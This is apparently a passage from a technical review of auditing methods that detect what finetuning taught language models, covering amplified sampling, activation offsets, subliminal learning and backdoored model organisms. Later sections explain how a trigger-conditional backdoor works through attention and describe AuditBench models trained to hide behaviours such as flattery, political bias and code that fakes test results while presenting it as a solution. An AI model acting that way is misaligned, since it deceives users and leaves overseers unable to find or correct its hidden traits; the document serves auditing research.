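Amplification finds behaviours but makes them look far more common than they are. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) builds on it to estimate the real rates. The software can compute how likely each text is with and without amplification, so it can correct for the difference. For example, if amplification makes a harmful answer 300 times as likely, that answer should count as 1/300 of a harmful answer. Developers have also taken up amplification, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it.

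### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

Brzozowski and colleagues use the same amplification to recover specific facts from the finetuning data. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, leaves out the chat template and starts from five empty or vague prefills, such as "The". It scores each possible next token as

score(v) = (1 + β) log p_ft(v) − β log p_base(v).

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for sampling. Each token's probability is proportional to p_ft(v) × (p_ft(v)/p_base(v))^β, which is its finetuned probability multiplied by a factor that grows with how much finetuning raised that probability.

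The bonus can favour nonsense. At β = 1, a token whose probability rose from 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in a million would get a weight of 10, more than a token to which both models gave a probability of 90%. A cutoff prevents this by keeping only tokens that the finetuned model considers reasonably likely:

p_ft(v) ≥ α × (the highest p_ft of any token).

Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.0001 to 0.02, while "the" stays at 0.3 and is the finetuned model's most likely token. The table gives both tokens' weights at β = 1.

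| Token | p_ft | p_base | Weight, p_ft²/p_base |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under ordinary sampling, "cake" has about 6% of the two tokens' combined probability. With amplification it has 4/4.3, or about 93%. At α = 0.05 the cutoff is 0.015, so "cake" remains. At α = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.03, which removes "cake" before amplification can raise its probability.

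The default settings are β = 1 and α = 0.1, with ten samples of up to 300 tokens from each prefill. Brzozowski and colleagues tested these settings on Minder and colleagues' 20 model organisms finetuned on false claims. For each organism, another language model, Qwen3.5-122B, read the 50 samples, described what the finetuning had taught, and graded its own description three times from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required two to four specific facts, such as names or numbers, and a 5 required at least five.

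Some samples repeated specific figures from the training documents. Given an empty prompt, the version of Gemma 3 1B trained on the false drug approval wrote about a unanimous 12–0 vote for the drug Relyvrio. Given the prompt "The", it wrote that the drug reduced functional decline by 37%.

The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 organisms. Activation offsets averaged 2.42 under the same grading. Three of the four organisms below 4 were versions of Qwen3 32B, the largest model. Brzozowski and colleagues count 19 wins over activation offsets, with the cake-baking version of Qwen3 32B as the exception. But both methods scored 4 on the Roman concrete version of Qwen3 1.7B, so there were 18 wins.

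A description can get a high grade even if some details are wrong, because the rubric allows minor inventions. One cake description listed a quarter cup each of vinegar, olive oil and vanilla, but the key claims about cakes specify a quarter cup only for the vanilla. One of the samples behind that description also used softened butter, although the model had learned to use frozen butter. An auditor without the training documents would have trouble telling recalled details from invented ones.

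### Samples without amplification

When β is 0, the samples come from the finetuned model alone. At the default cutoff, this lowered the average grade from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen3 32B. Brzozowski and colleagues conclude that amplification is needed to reveal what large models learned from finetuning, but their results with other cutoffs suggest a different explanation for much of the drop.

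| β | Gemma 3 1B, α = 0 | Gemma 3 1B, α = 0.1 | Qwen3 32B, α = 0 | Qwen3 32B, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

Without amplification, Qwen3 32B scored 1.82 with the default cutoff and 3.13 with no cutoff (α = 0), so the cutoff accounts for much of the low score. The cutoff probably removed the tokens that would have begun a text about the finetuning subject, as truncation can do to any rare subject. Amplification still helps without the cutoff, but β = 1 raises the score by 0.83, compared with 1.67 at the default cutoff. Gemma did better with the cutoff, which probably made its text more coherent.

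With β and α both at 0, the software only samples text from the finetuned model, without a template, so it requires neither a base model nor any probabilities. It still scores 2.84 and 3.13, higher than the averages of 2.40 and 2.07 for activation offsets on the same two models. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from its neutral inputs. This supports the suspicion that Minder and colleagues' agent without offsets would have done better if it could have sampled from vague prefills instead of sending chat messages.

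### Fairness to activation offsets

The grading favours a method that writes out facts. Minder and colleagues' original rubric gave credit for facts stated in general terms, so a description that mentioned unusually hot ovens could score above one that mentioned only baking. Brzozowski and colleagues' stricter rubric gives no credit for such statements, so a description of the subject without a specific name or number scores 2, however accurate it is.

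An offset, read as a list of tokens or through steering, would rarely reveal a vote count. Activation offsets never scored below 2 in this test, so they identified at least the rough subject of all 20 organisms. The stricter rubric is reasonable for measuring how many facts a method recovers, but it gives little evidence about which method better detects a narrow finetune.

The procedure also differs from the original. Minder and colleagues let their agent question the models and averaged its grades over several runs. In the new test, one agent wrote a single description from each method's output, apparently without questioning the models. This probably hurt activation offsets, because an agent that saw tokens about baking could otherwise have asked about oven temperatures. The effect may be modest, though, since questioning the models in the original study only slightly increased how often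 GPT-5 scored at least 4, even under the more generous rubric.

The scores also depend on which agent writes the descriptions. When GPT OSS 120B wrote them instead of Qwen3.5-122B, Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged at least 4 on all 20 organisms. Brzozowski and colleagues don't report repeating this test for activation offsets. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same agents and number of prompts, and grade the subject separately from the facts. Contrastive Decoding Diffing would probably still score higher on facts, since a gap of about two points is large.

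Contrastive Decoding Diffing is also much faster than activation offsets, which need many calls to a grading model to choose the steering strength. On the three smaller models, it took an average of 17 seconds, compared with 2,906 for activation offsets, a ratio of about 170. On Qwen3 32B, the ratio was 41. However, both output methods need scores for more tokens than most commercial services provide. Contrastive Decoding Diffing doesn't work with only the few most likely tokens, and Diff Mining would have to fill in the missing values.

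### Models trained on reasoning questions

A language model wrote the documents used to teach the false claims, which may make the claims unusually easy to recover. Brzozowski and colleagues therefore finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on four existing sets of reasoning questions, and on a mixture of all four. In each case, they trained one model on answers alone and another on answers with written reasoning. The table shows the grades for Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which were the same in all three gradings.

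| Dataset | Questions | Answers alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Formal cause and effect | 5 | 4 |
| COPA | Everyday cause and effect | 5 | 5 |
| Corr2Cause | Inferring causes from correlations | 5 | 4 |
| TRAM | Dates and times | 5 | 3 |
| Mixture | All of the above | 4 | 5 |

Activation offsets never scored above 2. For the CLadder model trained on answers alone, the agent concluded from the offsets that the finetuning was about certifying medical disability. It had invented this plausible subject from a few ambiguous tokens, including "Syndrome" and "strict".

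Contrastive Decoding Diffing recovered the form of the questions, including their instructions and the made-up variable names in CLadder. But it missed the written reasoning in the CLadder, Corr2Cause and TRAM models, three of the five trained on such reasoning. A grade of 4 requires a mention of reasoning, so the grades for CLadder and Corr2Cause seem too high. Some samples may have reached the 300-token limit before any reasoning began, because Corr2Cause questions can be very long. This explanation is less likely for TRAM because its questions are short.

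Some details in the descriptions may reflect the prefills more than the training. The agent listed years such as 1927 and ages such as 72 as features of the CLadder data, but the prefill "In" naturally leads to a year, and "A" to a phrase like "72-year-old man".

The description recovered for the mixture model included the line "Today Date: 09 Mar 2026", which the researchers probably did not intend to teach it. Llama's chat template inserts a date, so the model had probably memorised the day the researchers formatted its training data.

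### The case of Dr. Elena Rodriguez

Contrastive Decoding Diffing also recovered a detail nobody had meant to teach. The same invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in samples from all five sets of false claims, variously as a baking scientist, the chair of a drug committee, a software executive, a political researcher and an archaeological chemist.

The expert's name came from Claude Sonnet, which wrote the training documents. When prompted for documents on unrelated subjects, it often gave the expert the same name. The smaller models learned the name along with the false claims during finetuning, and it reappeared in their samples. Brzozowski and colleagues checked this by searching the training documents. The table compares the results with 200 samples per subject, 50 from each of four models.

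| Subject | Training documents naming her | Samples naming her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Programming comment | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For the first four subjects, this is good evidence for each step from Claude to the samples. She appeared somewhat less often in the samples than in the documents, perhaps partly because the samples were shorter. In the concrete samples, the model could also name Dr. Marina Castelletti instead, a character from the false claims who appeared in 98.9% of the documents.

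The cake-baking result doesn't fit, because one woman's name was 98 times as common in the samples as in the documents. Brzozowski and colleagues note that Claude first wrote original documents and then expanded them. They suggest that a different version of Claude may have added the name mostly during the expansion, which their search would have missed, but they could not confirm this from the released files.

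The search may also have missed mentions of her under a different title. One of the two cake-baking documents that Kocher and colleagues reprint names its instructor as Chef Elena Rodriguez, Master Baker, and a search for "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" would not have matched that name. If only 0.5% of the documents named her, two documents chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including one that did. This explanation is only a guess, because Brzozowski and colleagues describe their figure as the share of documents that mention her by name, but searching for the name without a title would test it.

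The samples contained other signs of their origin. The figure 47% appeared in texts about the drug, the programming comment and Roman concrete, and words such as "groundbreaking" came up in all five subjects. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the agent concluded, unprompted, that the training data was synthetic or fictional. One reason was that the same author seemed to work in both baking and molecular biology.

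### Default invented names

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) followed up by asking models directly for invented experts. They gave 30 prompts to each of nine versions of Claude, such as a request for a short biography of a fictional marine biologist. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4 used it in 30% of its answers and Elena Rodriguez in about one in six. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, Rodriguez did not appear.

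Models from other developers defaulted to different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and GPT models used Elara Voss in up to 23%. A default name can therefore help identify which model wrote a set of training documents, and perhaps which version. With only 30 prompts per version, though, the difference between 6% and 10% is one answer.

Brzozowski and Chung also argue that models produce fixed pairs of characters far more often than chance, but the evidence for this is weaker. When asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 60% of its answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the choices were independent, both names would appear together in 18% of answers, or about five. They appeared together in 23%, or seven. Over all nine versions, the pair appeared about 26 times, roughly twice as often as independent choices would predict, which suggests a real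 but moderate association.

The researchers attribute the decline of the name Elena Vasquez in later versions to deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but ordinary changes to the training data could also explain it. Suppressing a name may also just make another more common. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 44,782 stories by 20 models, found that fixed lists of banned names had this effect.

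How often a model uses a name can be a poor guide to how common the name was in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse". One of the models was a version of OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words.

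The share was 3.0% in the supervised finetuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno think alignment training may favour these stories for avoiding copyrighted characters and adult content, but they did not test this. For most subjects, Elena Rodriguez appeared about as often in the samples as in the documents, perhaps because those models learned her name simply by predicting text. After preference training or reinforcement learning, a small share of the data can dominate the output.

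Default names are also spreading on the web, which makes their origin harder to trace. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a public research repository, and found 1,655 records of papers from nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A future model could learn the name from such pages even if its developer never trained it on Claude's outputs.

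## Why finetuning changes a model's response to unrelated inputs

Finetuning changes a model's weights, and a model uses most of its weights whatever it reads. So training on documents about cakes will change its response to a page about a library, at least slightly. That doesn't explain why the change so often points towards cakes, but a simplified case shows one way this can happen.

### A toy derivation

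This is an illustration, and real networks are far more complicated. Take a single linear layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Suppose every input is the sum of a component c that all texts share and a component u that depends on the text:

x = c + u.

Suppose also that every finetuning example pushes the layer's output in the same direction g, such as the direction that makes "cake" more likely. One step of gradient descent on an input x changes the weights by η g xᵀ, where η is the learning rate. Over n examples the changes add up to

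ΔW = η g (x₁ + … + xₙ)ᵀ ≈ η n g cᵀ,

because the shared components accumulate while the text-specific ones mostly cancel. The output for any later input x′ then shifts by

ΔW x′ ≈ η n (c · x′) g.

The shift always lies along g. The subject of the new text can affect its size, but not what it is about.

For example, let c be (2, 0, 0), let η be 0.05, and let the four finetuning inputs be (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). They sum to (8, 0, 0), so the weights behind the "cake" output change by 0.05 × (8, 0, 0) = (0.4, 0, 0). For a passage about a library with the input (2, 3, −1), the "cake" output rises by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, as it does for each finetuning input. The output stays the same only for inputs without the shared component, such as (0, 3, −1).

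The clearest shared component in a real network is a bias, a weight that the model adds to its activations whatever the input. Activations also have a nonzero average, which acts in a similar way. Assuming a constant push is less realistic, because the push weakens as the model learns and varies between tokens.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use a more general version of this calculation. For a small step on an input x′, the output f at another input x changes by approximately

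Δf(x) ≈ η J(x) J(x′)ᵀ g(x′),

where g(x′) is the push at x′ and J(x) records how much each output at x depends on each weight. In the toy layer, J(x) J(x′)ᵀ amounts to multiplying by the dot product x · x′. The change is zero only if the two inputs rely on separate weights or their effects happen to cancel, and neither is likely for two passages of English.

### Finetunes that act like an added vector

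If the toy derivation describes any real finetuning, some finetuned models should behave as though a constant vector had been added to their activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several that do in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied out-of-context reasoning, a model's use of information from its finetuning data in situations the data didn't cover, in Gemma 3 12B with four tasks.

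| Task | What the model learns from | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices that always favour the risky option, or always the safe one | Whether the model is a risk-taker |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | What the function does |
| Locations | Distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities | Which city it is |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Whether the model has a backdoor |

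The researchers finetuned the model with LoRA, in some runs on a single layer. A LoRA adapter adds a vector to the output of the component it modifies, and this vector can differ at every token. The researchers recorded the vector at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. For the three tasks without a backdoor, almost all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore added nearly the same direction, up to sign, to the unrelated passage as to the training example.

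Cosine similarity ignores length, and the researchers also ignored its sign, so the amount the adapter added could still vary with the text. A stricter test is to remove the adapter and add one fixed vector instead. Vectors averaged from the adapter's outputs reproduced part of the effect, though they generalised less well and varied more between runs. When Wang and colleagues trained a vector from scratch, without an adapter, it matched or outperformed LoRA on the three tasks without a backdoor. LoRA on every layer almost completely failed the Functions and Locations tests, probably because it overfitted.

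For Functions and Locations, the researchers added these vectors only at the tokens of the code name, such as "City 12345". These results show that one direction is enough to teach the concept, but they give little reason to expect a shift on text that never mentions the code name. For the risk tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the last token before the answer.

In the most surprising result, the model took risks only when the backdoor trigger was present, even though the researchers added the same vector with or without the trigger. Both the vector and LoRA were about 100% accurate on new examples of the same kind as the training data. But models trained with either method did worse than the original model when asked about the backdoor, so neither method produced out-of-context reasoning on this task.

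A constant vector can have a conditional effect because of attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and takes the most information from the tokens whose keys match best. If the vector makes the query match the trigger's key, the head will take information from the trigger when it is present, and otherwise no key will match. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they restored the original queries at the last token in every layer and the backdoor stopped working, though they call the evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, a backdoored model's activations can change on text without the trigger even though its behaviour doesn't. That would fit the faint traces of "hate" and whales that Petrowitsch and colleagues found.

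The logit lens may not decode an added vector into words related to its effect. For the model trained to play safe, it gave "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", and similar words in several other languages. For the model that had learned that its unnamed city was Tokyo, it gave the unrelated tokens "teger", "URI" and "engender". Retraining on the same function with a different random seed also produced vectors that had little in common. Apparently, many directions can have the same effect on behaviour, and only some of them decode to words related to that effect.

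### Where constant vectors fall short

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, measured how much a model can learn from added vectors alone. They trained four models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct boxed answer. In one version, they froze all the original weights and trained one vector per layer, which the model added at every token. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after training on the same kind of problem.

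| Model | Before training | Vectors only | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

For the first three models, the vectors scored 5 to 7 points below full finetuning but produced 88% to 94% of its improvement. For the Instruct model, they matched full finetuning. On MATH, a harder test, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 51.4% with vectors trained on MATH problems and 44.5% with full finetuning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.1% with the vectors and 27.4% with full finetuning.

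Some of the improvement may come from learning to box answers, a format change that applies to every problem and that a constant vector could teach. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer scores zero, which may be why two of the models began near zero. The remaining gap suggests that full finetuning also learns adjustments that depend on the input. Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always closes the gap, but on GSM8K LoRA stayed 1 to 2.4 points below full finetuning for all four models.

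An activation offset, as an average over unrelated text, would miss most of these input-dependent adjustments.

### Removing the offset

An offset could be a harmless by-product that does nothing for the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this by removing it. The researchers run the base and finetuned models on the same text, and at every position they replace the part of the finetuned activation that lies along the offset δ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

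h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_finetuned, where P = δδᵀ / |δ|².

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. If δ is (0, 1, 0), the base activation is (0.6, −0.7, 0.8) and the finetuned activation is (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), then h̃ is (0.5, −0.7, 0.7). Only the second component returns to its old value. The causal effect is the resulting change in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

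effect = loss with h̃ − loss with h_finetuned.

A positive effect means the offset was helping the model. Minder and colleagues expected a positive effect on the finetuning documents and a negative one on web text. They tested Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and averaged over three of the sets of false claims.

On the finetuning documents, the effect was clearly positive for all three models. On web text it was negative for Qwen and Llama, meaning they predicted ordinary text better without the offset. For comparison, the researchers repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat data. Completely random directions would have been too easy a comparison, since the model may hardly use them. Replacement along the 64 directions had almost no effect for Qwen and Llama.

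Gemma was the exception. Removing its offset slightly raised the loss on web text, but no more than replacing activations along the comparison directions did. Minder and colleagues think that finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting base-model values along almost any direction disrupted the model, which would hide any benefit from removing the offset. On the finetuning documents, Gemma's offset still had a much larger effect than the comparison directions.

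The researchers call the offset a form of overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind, which this experiment doesn't test. A model that had learned to expect cake documents would show the same pattern, and might predict new cake documents as well as the ones it was trained on. The result is good evidence for the narrower claim that the model makes a shift that helps on the finetuning data and also applies it where it does harm.

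### Mixing in web text

In the toy derivation, every training example is about cakes, so training doesn't penalize use of the shared component. Suppose cake documents contain the shared component c, with a squared length of 4, and a component k that web text lacks, with a squared length of 1. If training on cake documents alone raises the "cake" output by 1, then 0.8 of the rise comes from c and appears on all text, and only 0.2 comes from k. If the data also includes web text, on which the output should not rise, the layer can fit both only by getting the whole increase from k, so the shift on unrelated text disappears.

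Minder and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on the same three models, adding up to 80,000 passages of web text to the 40,000 finetuning documents. Just 4,000 passages substantially weakened the traces. With 80,000, steering with the offset made the models' answers hardly more similar to the finetuning data than their ordinary answers were.

The auditing agent mostly failed once there was as much web text as finetuning data, although its grades were low only on average, so it may still have described the topic correctly in some cases. In Qwen, a few relevant tokens remained at every ratio of web text to finetuning data.

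Adding web text also made the models learn the false claims less well. The smallest addition reduced Llama's traces to the baseline level, but it also lowered the model's score for believing the claims. The same happened to a lesser degree in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents likewise weakened both the traces and the beliefs. Part of the reduction in traces may therefore have occurred because the models learned less, rather than because their learning was better targeted.

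The causal test gives some evidence of better targeting. In models trained with two passages of web text per document, the offset had about half its usual effect on the finetuning documents, even though these models had trained for three times as many steps. Removing the offset in these models slightly raised the loss on web text. Minder and colleagues suggest that the offset had come to reflect the web text as well, which would make it useful on that text. But the longer training may also have moved these models further from their base, as with Gemma. The comparison directions came from the unmixed models, so the comparison doesn't rule this out.

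Blocking the offset was less effective than changing the data. The researchers finetuned new models while removing the directions of the five original offsets from the activations throughout training. Substantial traces remained, and the agent's grades fell for only one of the three models. Apparently, a constant shift still lowered the training loss, and the models learned it along other directions. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that different random seeds produce different vectors for the same task.

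### The subliminal learning theorem

The toy derivation assumes that the finetuning examples all push the model in the same direction. A theorem about subliminal learning reaches a related conclusion without that assumption. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on the teacher's outputs, such as the number sequences that gave Qwen a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and offered a theoretical explanation. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), the argument considers a single step of gradient descent from starting weights that the teacher and student share.

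The reasoning is short when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and d the small change that training made to the teacher's. The teacher's output on an input x has then changed by about J(x)d. One small step towards that output changes the student's weights by

s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) d.

The dot product of the two changes is

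d · s = η |J(x)d|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if J(x)d is zero, doesn't move at all. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

J(x)d also connects the theorem to neutral inputs because, if the outputs are logits, it is approximately the logit difference that Diff Mining measures. A student can learn about the teacher's training from unrelated text only because that training changed the teacher's outputs on such text.

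The guarantee covers the teacher's training loss, not every trait the teacher has. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and outputs their dot product with the input. Training moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.1), which changes its output on the input (1, −1) by 0.2. Training the student to match that output, with η = 0.5, moves its weights to (0.1, −0.1). The dot product of the two changes is 0.02, which is positive as the theorem requires, but the student's second weight has moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's. A trait that depended only on that weight would get weaker. Training on many varied inputs makes this less likely, and Li and colleagues argue that random noise works well in small networks because it engages all of their internal features.

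The theorem also doesn't cover the later steps of training, when the student's weights have moved away from their starting values. Kitkana and Arora tested these later steps with small networks that had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, against 10% by chance, though its training included no images of digits.

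A slight but consistent alignment between the student's updates and better digit recognition was enough to pass on the skill. The updates also pointed towards better recognition at 78% of the steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the aligned part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs about as well as before.

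A student that shares its teacher's starting weights doesn't always noticeably pick up the teacher's new behaviour. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained networks to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then taught the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that started from the same weights learned only from the teachers' digit outputs on images of digits. In a small, fully connected network, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as its teacher. In two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the student almost never did. Learning the clothing error had hardly changed how those networks responded to digits.

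### Subliminal learning in language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) connects subliminal learning with the constant-vector account. The teacher was usually an ordinary model with a system prompt such as "You love cats." Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to this teacher, because it has the same weights as the student. But the paper found that the prompt acted much like a vector added to the activations, and adding a vector is equivalent to changing a bias.

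They trained students on the teacher's number sequences and computed each student's average change in activation. This change pointed in nearly the same direction as the one caused by the teacher's prompt. When they replaced the student's activation along this direction with the original model's, much as Minder and colleagues do, more than half of the preference disappeared, so a single vector explains much of the effect but not all of it. Students also learned to imitate random vectors with no recognisable meaning, so a model can acquire a constant shift that doesn't correspond to any trait anyone would think to test.

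Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't require shared starting weights, although the theorem might suggest it does. Sharing them still helps greatly. The researchers finetuned small Pythia models to favour an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained other models, the students, on the sequences. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any student in a comparison group, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

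| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The same study supports the idea of a constant shift. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so most of the signal in OLMo must lie in how the numbers depend on their context.

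The two studies disagree about which training methods produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found none with full finetuning or with plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for all weights. Tang and colleagues found it when they combined the two methods and used a much higher learning rate. Their model was far smaller, but the result shows that subliminal learning doesn't depend on LoRA. The offsets in fully finetuned models also suggest this.

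### Artefact or general effect

Minder and colleagues suspect that readable traces are largely an artefact of how researchers build model organisms. Tens of thousands of documents about one false claim are far more uniform than the data for a commercial model. The causal test and the mixing experiment both support this view. The lack of clear traces after ordinary chat training is weaker evidence for it, because chat data has no single subject for even a perfect method to find.

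Alternatively, finetuning may generally leave such traces, and activation offsets may be too weak to detect them in mixed data. Diff Mining's lead over offsets on diluted cake data supports this, as do some of Minder and colleagues' own results. When they mixed ordinary chat data into the training data of the models that give harmful advice, the traces weakened, but the agent still scored higher with offsets than with 50 prompts and no offsets. The models also remained misaligned.

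They also examined three models that other researchers had finetuned to interpret images of food, medical images or satellite photographs. These datasets were much more varied than the false claims, and the tokens and steered answers showed almost no trace of them. Yet an agent that saw only those tokens and answers could combine several faint clues, and it described the training better than an agent with 50 prompts and no offsets. It did worse when it also had five prompts, often because it got sidetracked by asking the models about imaginary pictures.

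The two views are partly about different things. Some change on unrelated text is almost unavoidable, and researchers can measure very small changes, since the log-probability test detected a single step of training on one conversation. Whether the change reveals a subject depends much more on the data. A constant push towards the subject lowers the training loss when all the data is about that subject, but raises it when the data is mixed. The strong traces in most model organisms are therefore probably exaggerated by their training, though weaker traces can survive in more realistic models.

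It is uncertain how much of the traces remains when the finetuning data is mixed with other data, because the models with weaker traces in the mixing experiment had often learned less. A fairer comparison would train on each mixture until the models had learned the false claims equally well, then look for traces with both activation offsets and Diff Mining. If neither method found traces in the models trained on mixed data, the traces would be an artefact of uniform data. If only Diff Mining found them, the offsets would be failing to detect traces that were still there.

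## Traits that neutral inputs miss

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces of finetuning that appear on unrelated inputs. A trait can also be hard to find with such inputs if the model shows it only under certain conditions.

### Conditions for a trait to appear

Constant traits, such as a sarcastic manner, a favourite subject or a formatting habit, affect nearly everything a model writes. Situational traits appear only in certain situations. For example, a model can flatter a poet only after someone has shown it a poem, and it can lie about its work only when the work comes up. Triggered traits, such as backdoors, depend on a signal that may be unrelated to the behaviour. Abilities appear only when the model attempts a task that requires them.

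In generated text, the share of samples that show a trait is roughly

q × r,

where q is the probability that a sample contains the right conditions and r is the probability that the model then shows the trait. For a constant trait, q is close to 1. Suppose instead that a model flatters 80% of the people who show it a poem, and that one sample in 10,000 contains such a conversation. Only 0.008% of samples would show the flattery, and a thousand samples would have about a 92% chance of showing none.

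Training examples usually contain the conditions that bring out a trait as well as the trait itself, so finetuning can raise q too. If the model had learned flattery from thousands of conversations about poems, it might write such a conversation in one of every 20 samples, and 4% of all samples would show the flattery. Neutral inputs can therefore sometimes reveal a trait that appears only under certain conditions. The trigger words that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in samples from the chat template are an extreme case.

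Comparing a model with its base model can reveal a trait even when the conditions for it never appear in samples, because a small rise in the probability of a related token is enough. But the rise has to occur on the text that the researchers use. Kocher and colleagues found signs of some hidden biases only on matching text, such as school mathematics.

### Broad training

Some traits appear consistently only in one kind of input. Chat training gives a model a manner that shows in almost every reply, yet *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports little or no readable trace of it on web text. The researchers compared the chat and pretrained versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have the real training data, so they measured similarity to a public set of chat examples instead.

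The offsets did no better than the baselines, either in the tokens they produced or in how closely steered answers resembled chat data. The one clear exception was the handful of Chinese phrases from Qwen. For Llama 3.2 1B, the grader also marked "#", "import" and "def" as relevant to chat training, but the researchers consider them false positives. These tokens came from the chat model's activations, without subtraction.

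Neutral web text may miss a model's chat manner because chat data has no single subject. The model may also tie that manner to the chat template's tokens, which web text lacks. Measuring the offset on ordinary conversations, with the template included, would test the second explanation.

Neutral inputs showed faint signs of training on one broad field, as in the three models finetuned to interpret specialised images. The prompt "Tell me about this image", sent with no image attached, revealed the training more clearly. The base model typically refused, but the finetuned models often described an image like those in their training data. Even without an image, the prompt matched the task they had been trained on.

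### Training models to hide a behaviour

Situational traits are harder to find when the model also denies having them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test how well auditors can find such traits. Each plays a fictional model called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some of these behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many replies, but others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. A third, when given an impossible problem, writes code that returns the expected test results and presents it as a real solution.

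The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they finetuned a model on 3,000 conversations that tested or demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, training it only on the assistant's messages. For synthetic document finetuning, they used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

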